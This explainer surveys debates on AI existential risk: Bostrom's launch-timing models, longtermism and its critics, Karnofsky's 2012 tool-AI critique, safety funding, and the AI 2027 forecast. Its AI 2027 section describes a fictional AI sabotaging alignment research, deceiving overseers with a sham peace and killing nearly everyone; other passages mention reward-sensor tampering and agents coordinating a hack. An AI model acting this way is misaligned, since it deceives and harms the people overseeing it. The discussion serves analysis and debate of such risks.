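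### How long to wait for a safer launch

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people keep dying of other causes. It is worth waiting another year as long as the fall in risk does more for life expectancy than the year's deaths take away. The best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom set at 1/40, and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he set at 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress is r. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8.1 months to fall to the threshold, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years.

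| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is worthwhile only if the risk starts high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is slower, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is faster, the risk soon becomes acceptable. An "acceptable" risk can still be very high by ordinary standards. Anyone following the middle row would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

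The short waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but most people die old, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to roughly a decade. The true wait would be a little shorter, because the people now alive are getting older, but Bostrom's simple model clearly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

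He then allowed for people who care less about the distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to them, and the 40 years are worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

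People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represented this with a formula from health economics, under which twice as many years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. Combined with the discounting and the better quality of life, this brings the wait in the same example to 1.1 years.

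Bostrom's more elaborate models distinguish the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is built from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on. If AGI is available today, the best pause is 1.3 years when the risk is 20% and 3.6 months (0.3 years) when it is 5%. Both pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down, so their short lengths depend heavily on the schedule he chose.

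If people could also shorten the time before AGI, doing so would often be best, because they would reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summed up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so he thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off favors launching even sooner.

Bostrom warned that a badly run pause could drive research underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He was more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thought current leads were only a few months. He also wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, which mattered because people were debating proposals to slow AI down that year.

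### What critics objected to

The paper shocked many readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose views on AI owe much to Bostrom, accused him in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström expected readers to conclude that the world should rush ahead. If challenged, Bostrom could then say that he had only explored one moral view. Häggström also complained that the paper contains nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

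Much of the debate took place in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue matters, but said it belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for a future paper he might never write.

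Another reader rebuilt the model to test how much that omission matters, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the formula the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. Wherever safety research was making progress, every wait in Bostrom's table rose to at least four years. So people who care mostly about themselves but a little about posterity would choose quite differently from Bostrom's model.

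The same reader also proposed a grimmer bargain, in which we could give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. In the simplest model this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, but almost everyone would call it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy goes up and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although his paper lists that figure in a table of "acceptable AI-risk". He also said that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. That is reasonable, but if fairness and the manner of death can outweigh life expectancy in the reader's bargain, they might also outweigh it in the decision to launch.

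Other critics objected that the models leave out the possibility that a superintelligence obeying a few powerful people would condemn everyone else to something worse than death. Some also said that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom had calculated that falling death rates would justify a longer wait, but he hadn't estimated how likely death rates were to fall. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make delay less harmful, but noted that it had been slow so far.

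Bostrom's most important reply was that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own view all things considered. He described it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty in which rival theories get seats according to how plausible they are, and he wanted to know how that caucus would vote. He conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly. Some readers, however, welcomed its conclusion for its own sake, and one rejected any moral view on which 10^23 possible people always outweigh the billions who are alive.

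### The case for strong longtermism

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a view close to the one that reader rejected. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that the expected number of future people is so large that even an action's small effects on the far future can outweigh all its present effects. Their main estimate is 10^24 future lives. They also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, about ten billion people per century for a million years.

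Most things we do today will make no predictable difference in a thousand years, so their argument needs more than a large future. They look for actions that could move the world into a state that would then last. Extinction and permanent control by an AI with bad goals are both such states. They conservatively guess that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for roughly $4,000.

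| Expected future lives | Lives' worth of benefit per $100 on AI safety | Lives saved per $100 on bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.025 |

The comparison with bednets does not depend much on the exact numbers. On the restricted estimate, AI safety spending would still be more effective than bednets even if it were a thousand times less effective than they suppose.

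Greaves and MacAskill also wanted to persuade people who don't think it would be a loss if future generations never existed. If a hostile AI took over but left people alive, or if new people would exist either way, the quality of their lives would still depend on what happened now. Greaves and MacAskill can therefore use AI to defend longtermism without claiming that it is good to create more happy people. They then argue that we ought to help the far future when so much is at stake and doing so requires neither great personal sacrifice nor serious wrongdoing.

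### Thorstad's reply and the time of perils

David Thorstad, who also criticised the singularity hypothesis, thinks such calculations overlook later risks. Preventing extinction this century gives humanity a long future only if it also survives the following centuries. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he assumed that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. If r is 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a 64% chance of surviving the next one as well. The whole future is then worth 0.8v + 0.64v + ..., or only 4v.

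Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. If we survive, we get this century and whatever we can expect after it, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and removing it entirely is worth one century. These values don't depend on r, because a higher r means more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect. This is awkward for longtermists, who often stress how high the risk is. With a steady 20% risk per century, lowering this century's risk to 19% is worth about five years of civilisation, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

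Bostrom's figure holds only if people who survive the present danger face very little risk afterwards. Longtermists therefore answer Thorstad that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They think the risk is unusually high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. The table uses Thorstad's approach to calculate the value of lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if the risk per century stays at 20% through the time of perils and then falls to 0.01%.

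| Length of the time of perils, including this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |

The longtermist argument thus requires the period of danger to be short and the risk to fall very steeply afterwards. Longtermists have offered several reasons to expect this. People might settle other planets, so no single disaster could kill everyone, or become wiser. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for his AI forecasts, suggested that we are rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and that faster growth could shorten this stage.

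Thorstad doubts that any of these reasons can justify such a steep fall. Settling Mars would help against asteroids and perhaps pandemics, but it would give little protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people there. For someone worried about AI, the strongest reason to expect the fall is that AI itself could reduce other risks. In his 2026 paper Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If it did so reliably for millions of years, solving alignment once would secure most of the future. But the longtermist case for working on AI then depends on the Singularity forecast for both the danger and the protection. Someone who expects AI to stay much weaker, as Thorstad does, has less reason to believe in either.

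### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Longtermists also have to explain why a very small chance of affecting a huge number of people should decide what we do. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed at least 10^16 future lives, and one millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8, so the expected gain is at least 10^8 lives.

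Häggström wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of success. A president who followed the arithmetic might order a nuclear attack to kill everyone in Germany, because the expected loss from the weapon would be 10^10 future lives, over a hundred times the country's population.

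Most longtermists would refuse to attack because they accept moral limits on killing innocent people, and because such an attack could itself start a catastrophic war. But neither reason helps with the less extreme question of where to give money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation to AI safety has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The same money spent on bednets would have a 2.5% chance of saving a life.

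One reply is that we should judge the whole project instead of each donation. A single vote rarely decides an election either, but people still have reason to vote if enough is at stake. A society that spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety might lower the risk by whole percentage points, and it is reasonable to insure against a danger of that size. This reply works only if the risk is large and spending reduces it. It would not support a project whose chance of success was one in a trillion.

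The other option is to change the decision rule, for example by ignoring probabilities below some threshold or capping how valuable an outcome can be. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this is harder than it looks. If you were certain to receive a good life, it would seem like an excellent trade to multiply the benefit a thousandfold in exchange for a 0.1% lower chance of getting it. But if you made the same kind of trade 20,000 times, you would end up with a chance of about one in 500 million of an unimaginably large benefit. To avoid this, you have to turn down a trade that looks excellent on its own, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Expected-value reasoning has bizarre results in extreme cases, but so do its rivals, and people who distrust it can reasonably prefer arguments that don't rely on such cases.

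### Acting on AI risk without longtermism

Such an argument can be made if the near-term risk from AI is high, because the expected deaths among people now alive are enough to justify a serious effort. Each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as die worldwide in fifteen months.

We can also apply Greaves and MacAskill's guess to only the people alive today. If a billion dollars lowers the risk by one chance in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That would be a bargain by the standards of American government agencies, which routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman similarly argued in 2023 that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments in spending far more to prevent catastrophes. But bednets save a life for about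 a third of $12,500, so a donor would save more lives through AI safety only if the money were at least a little over three times as effective as Greaves and MacAskill supposed.

Longtermism makes a much larger difference to how long we should wait. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, an assumption that favours speed. Someone who counts only the living, and counts each death equally, should accept a delay of about fifteen months to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In 2003, Bostrom would have accepted a delay of ten million years for the same reduction.

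## GiveWell's 2012 review of the Singularity Institute and its author's change of mind

Donors kept asking GiveWell whether they should support the Singularity Institute, so it had to decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous benefit. Holden Karnofsky advised against supporting the institute in a post for GiveWell (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and he regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 he gave his full reasons on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read them. Four years later he made AI risk a major priority of his grantmaking.

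### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, imagined that the institute's researchers had built a superintelligence, written a formal argument that its goals were friendly to humans, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched the machine on. The argument might contain an error, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world that showed up only after it had begun to change things. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. He thought that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and adjust them, and that the institute wanted to risk the world on an untested theory.

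Karnofsky also thought there was a safer kind of AI to build, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it displays the best route and the driver decides whether to take it. He believed that programmers could separate working out the best action from carrying it out in almost any software, so they could build a superhuman tool that had no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. People could then use it to work out how to make a safe agent. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent and, in his view, hardly argued for this assumption. He concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

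Karnofsky also found the institute's scenario too specific. It depended on a sudden jump to AI that surpassed humans in every way, but specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another. These programs might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

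He also had doubts about the organisation itself. It had published little, had few endorsements from relevant experts, and spent much of its time on blog posts and rationality training. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that justified this belief. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

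Some supporters replied that the stakes made the institute worth funding even if its chance of success was tiny. Karnofsky regarded this argument as a case of "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. In 2011 Karnofsky had proposed that donors combine any estimate of a charity's value with what they already know about charities in general, and give less weight to less certain estimates. In the simplest version, the estimate and the prior knowledge are each weighted by one divided by the square of their typical error.

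Suppose charities do about 1 unit of good per dollar, and most are within about 1 unit of that. If a careful study finds that a charity does 10 units, with a typical error of 1, a donor should weigh that finding and the average for charities equally and expect 5.5. If a rough argument suggests 1,000 units, with a typical error of 1,000, the donor should expect only about 1.001. A huge estimate can therefore deserve almost no attention, but this assumes that charities don't differ very much. If some are hundreds of times better than others, as effective altruists often say, donors should discount large estimates less steeply.

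### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted many of the complaints about how it was run. He agreed that its staff had often overestimated their rationality and had made little effort to win endorsements. He defended its blogging and training as a way to recruit. He said a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had neither. He and Yudkowsky also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, because they thought the danger was quite likely.

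Yudkowsky concentrated on the tool argument, pointing out that a program which chooses what to tell people also affects what they do. In an example he took from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true, so the answer scores very well on the measures the programmers chose. He added that people couldn't check many of a superhuman tool's answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have to trust it.

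He therefore thought that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also denied that the institute had neglected an obvious solution, since neither Good nor Vinge had proposed it, and Kurzweil preferred to merge with the machines. Much ordinary software already acted without waiting for human approval, such as the stability control in cars and programs that trade shares within a fraction of a second.

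Muehlhauser added that agents would be more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He expected a team that reckless to ignore safety theory too, so he thought stopping people from launching dangerous agents would be more useful than developing theories of friendliness.

### Tools that became agents

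Karnofsky was partly right about the first general-purpose AI systems. The chatbots of the early 2020s answered questions on almost any subject and left people to act on the answers, and their developers hadn't programmed them with an explicit goal for the world. But because deciding on an action and carrying it out are separate steps, developers could easily turn these chatbots into agents. They connected the chatbot to software that carries out its proposed actions and reports the results, so that it can choose the next step.

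Muehlhauser was right about the incentive to do this, because customers would rather have a finished program than instructions for writing one. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) gave the example of AI that did much of the engineering for a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. People can still restrict a system to giving advice, which removes some of the danger, but they lose the work it could have done, and their competitors may not accept the same restriction.

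Karnofsky had also expected programmers to be able to see how a tool reached its conclusions. By 2016 he accepted that the reasoning of modern AI systems is hard to inspect, because these systems learn from data instead of following rules people wrote. He also thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, might make a good agent easier to build than a good tool.

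His demand for experiments has held up better. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in his letter that by early 2025 more capable AI had made it easier to study safety empirically. Researchers can now test their ideas on real systems, which the institute couldn't do in 2012.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had revised his views on AI risk, effective altruists and what makes a project promising. He gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that they would have endorsed the institute if its arguments were sound. He took the experts' silence to mean that they had strong counterarguments, and guessed that the tool argument was one of them.

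In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He learned that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reason to dismiss it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, was a better test of expert opinion. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument. A conference in early 2015 finally convinced him that the experts had no hidden rebuttal.

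He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the risks of advanced AI. The experts' silence was therefore much weaker evidence of safety than he had thought, although this doesn't by itself show that the danger is large. He also decided to investigate strange-sounding ideas sooner.

Karnofsky had also come to think better of the people making the case. He found that staff at MIRI, as the institute was now called, and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) rarely relied on tiny probabilities and usually argued that the scenarios they feared had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening. He admitted that his social circle had changed, and that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He considered this a minor influence, but people are poor judges of how much their friends affect their opinions.

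### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how much was at stake, how little others were doing about it and how much progress extra effort could bring. Effective altruists call these criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability. In 2016, Karnofsky applied them to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Karnofsky rated the importance as extremely high because he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects to be mostly good, but feared that people might misuse such systems or lose control of them.

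The cause was neglected because very few of the many people working on AI were trying to reduce these risks. He had mainly doubted that the work was tractable, since it seemed futile to work on a technology that might be a century away and might use entirely different methods. He changed his mind after talking to researchers about problems they could already study. One such problem is that a system that learns by earning rewards might earn the most by tampering with the sensor that records them.

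Effective altruists sometimes turn the three criteria into a formula:

good done per extra dollar = good done per 1% of the problem solved × percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources × percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

The three factors measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem would save 4 million lives in expectation. If each 1% increase in resources removes 0.001% of the risk, it saves 4,000 lives, and a donor's cost per life depends on how much everyone else is already spending.

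| Yearly spending by all donors | Cost of a 1% increase | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $25 |
| $550 million | $5.5 million | $1,375 |
| $1.8 billion | $18 million | $4,500 |

The top row is the amount Elon Musk gave to AI safety research in 2015. The other two are rough totals for 2025 and 2026 from the funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which counts some grants twice. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so in this example AI safety is the better choice in 2025 but slightly worse in 2026. If we also counted all the people who might live in the future, AI safety would still be far ahead in every row.

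More funding doesn't always mean that a donor should leave. If better AI systems made research five times as productive, the cost in the bottom row would fall from $4,500 to $900. The new money might also go to different problems. By the bulletin's estimate, the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, but it includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people in the same programme as model safety, so research on alignment could still be short of funds.

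In 2015, Karnofsky worried that Musk's gift and the attention to Bostrom's book had made the cause less neglected just as he became convinced of it. He had a colleague survey the field and decided that it still needed much more money.

### Where the money goes now

Open Philanthropy made early grants to train researchers and start new groups, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now takes around 100 at a time, and more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

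Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown very quickly since then. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman wants to draw other leading mathematicians into AI safety.

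| Funder and cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and farm animals | Over $400 million | Growing |
| GiveWell, mainly global health | $418 million | Goal of at least $500 million |

The global health and animal total for 2025 comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). The GiveWell figures come from GiveWell (2026), whose year runs from February to January. The rows overlap because Coefficient Giving provides some of the money GiveWell directs. In 2025 GiveWell alone directed more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI, but in 2026 the AI figure is likely to be about twice as large.

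Funding for global health has also continued to grow. GiveWell's total rose by more than 20% in 2025, and about $53 million of it went to urgent needs caused by cuts in American foreign aid. The largest grant Coefficient Giving has ever announced is for bednets. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are giving the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million to supply bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

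Animal charities receive much less from the movement's smaller funds. The Animal Welfare Fund, which pools money from many donors, approved $2.48 million in the second half of 2025. EA Funds, which runs it, was impressed by its recent growth under a full-time head and is now setting up a Transformative AI Fund on the same model.

Some grants now combine AI with older causes. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme that offers $10–30 million for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The programme funds research and policy work but not new AI products.

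Berger worked mainly on global health for most of his career at the organisation, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had expected AI progress to slow, and he changed his mind as it continued. In principle, his staff try to divide the budget so that another dollar would do about as much good in any of their programmes. This is very hard to judge when one programme distributes bednets and another tries to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

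### Careers and the place of global poverty

Careers advice in effective altruism has moved further towards AI than funding has. In 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because its staff thought AGI might come by 2030. It kept its older advice on other causes online but planned to devote most of its new work to AI. The change makes sense if the staff are right about the date, because new recruits would have only a few years in which to make a difference. But many people first came to effective altruism because they wanted to help the poor or animals, and some members worried that newcomers with those interests would no longer find much help there.

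Members who want global poverty to stay central also point to the stronger evidence for that work. Researchers have tested bednets in randomised trials and can estimate how many lives they save. Nobody can measure how much a grant for alignment research lowers the risk of extinction, and a mistaken theory might go unnoticed for years. Karnofsky made much the same complaint about the Singularity Institute in 2012. Supporters of AI work reply that donors who fund only what they can measure will neglect new dangers until it is too late to prevent them.

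Peter Singer has often argued that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction from AI. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement. 61% preferred to use the movement's resources to relieve the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. But he thinks concern about AI has grown a great deal since then, and he no longer regards controlling AI as a long-term issue, because it could do extreme harm to people alive today even if humanity survived.

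## AI 2027 and the dispute over dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AGI arrives even sooner than the 2030 date that worried 80,000 Hours (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. It reached readers far beyond the usual circles, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Kokotajlo also had a good forecasting record. In a similar story from 2021, he had correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

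### How the authors built the scenario

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 its AI agents make progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

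In the scenario, this huge workforce speeds up software progress only about fourfold, because someone still has to choose good experiments and wait for computers to run them. Later systems choose the experiments too, and by September 2027 progress is about 50 times as fast as humans could manage. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the path from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

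Meanwhile, China steals OpenBrain's model and is soon only a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff notice signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI builds successors that share its goals, spreads through business and government, and negotiates a sham peace with China's AI, which is also misaligned. It waits until robots can keep it running without people, then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI. Alignment works, although the company has only a few months to check.

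The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find believable politics for it. The hopeful ending in AI 2027 therefore depends on luck, as Lifland acknowledged.

He also said that many details were unlikely on their own. For example, he gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the particular goals in the story. The dates and the order of the milestones are a fairer test of the forecast than such details.

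### The timeline model and its errors

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive in two ways. One was to extend a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon" by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled human. In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

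Jurkovic thought the horizon had to reach a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. They were unsure whether each doubling of the horizon would take as long as the last or 10% less time. The table shows when the trend alone would reach each target, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
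|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years. If the doublings keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them fit into 45 months, so the AI reaches any horizon, however long, by December 2028. Assuming this curve therefore almost guarantees an early date. Lifland gave it a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They argued that someone who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills needed for a two-month one, and that recent doublings had been faster than earlier ones, though they had only a few recent data points.

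Their other method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which they expected AI to approach the highest possible score in about 2026. They then added time for abilities the test leaves out, such as handling very large codebases and working without constant feedback. The code for this method miscalculated how much AI speeds up research along the way. In the example they gave, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the figure should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The mistake moved the model's median by about nine months.

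Lifland revised both models within weeks in response to criticism, moving his median from 2027 to 2029 for the first and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. His overall forecast had been 2030 from the start, because he suspected that the models were missing something. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced them with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

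### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* has a misleading title, because none of the timeline forecasts published with it had an overall median of 2027. The authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, or close to it. A forecaster can hold that view and still think the event will probably come later, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

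A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* complained that, by the authors' own dates, events would discredit their warning just before people needed it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for readability, had advised people at the launch to treat it as a faster-than-expected case.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. Lifland objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. He was right about the statistics, but the group had contributed to the confusion. Kokotajlo had told a reporter that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts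 storms ahead* (2025).

Lifland also published the two men's past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at almost every mental task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

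Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, and by late 2020 it had moved forty years closer. Two forecasters who worked together and saw the same evidence still differed by four years in January 2026. Both soon moved back towards earlier dates. By the spring, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

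### What had come true by August 2026

In August 2026, the group graded its scenario and found that AI had progressed 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The scenario's best prediction was the rise of coding agents in early 2026. The group had also expected China's best models to be about six months behind America's, and by one measure the gap was four months.

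Other predictions failed. The Chinese government had neither merged the country's AI projects nor rushed to buy computing power, both of which it does in mid-2026 in the story. The group judged that leading American companies were less secure against hackers than OpenBrain. Its largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen on the group's chosen survey measure.

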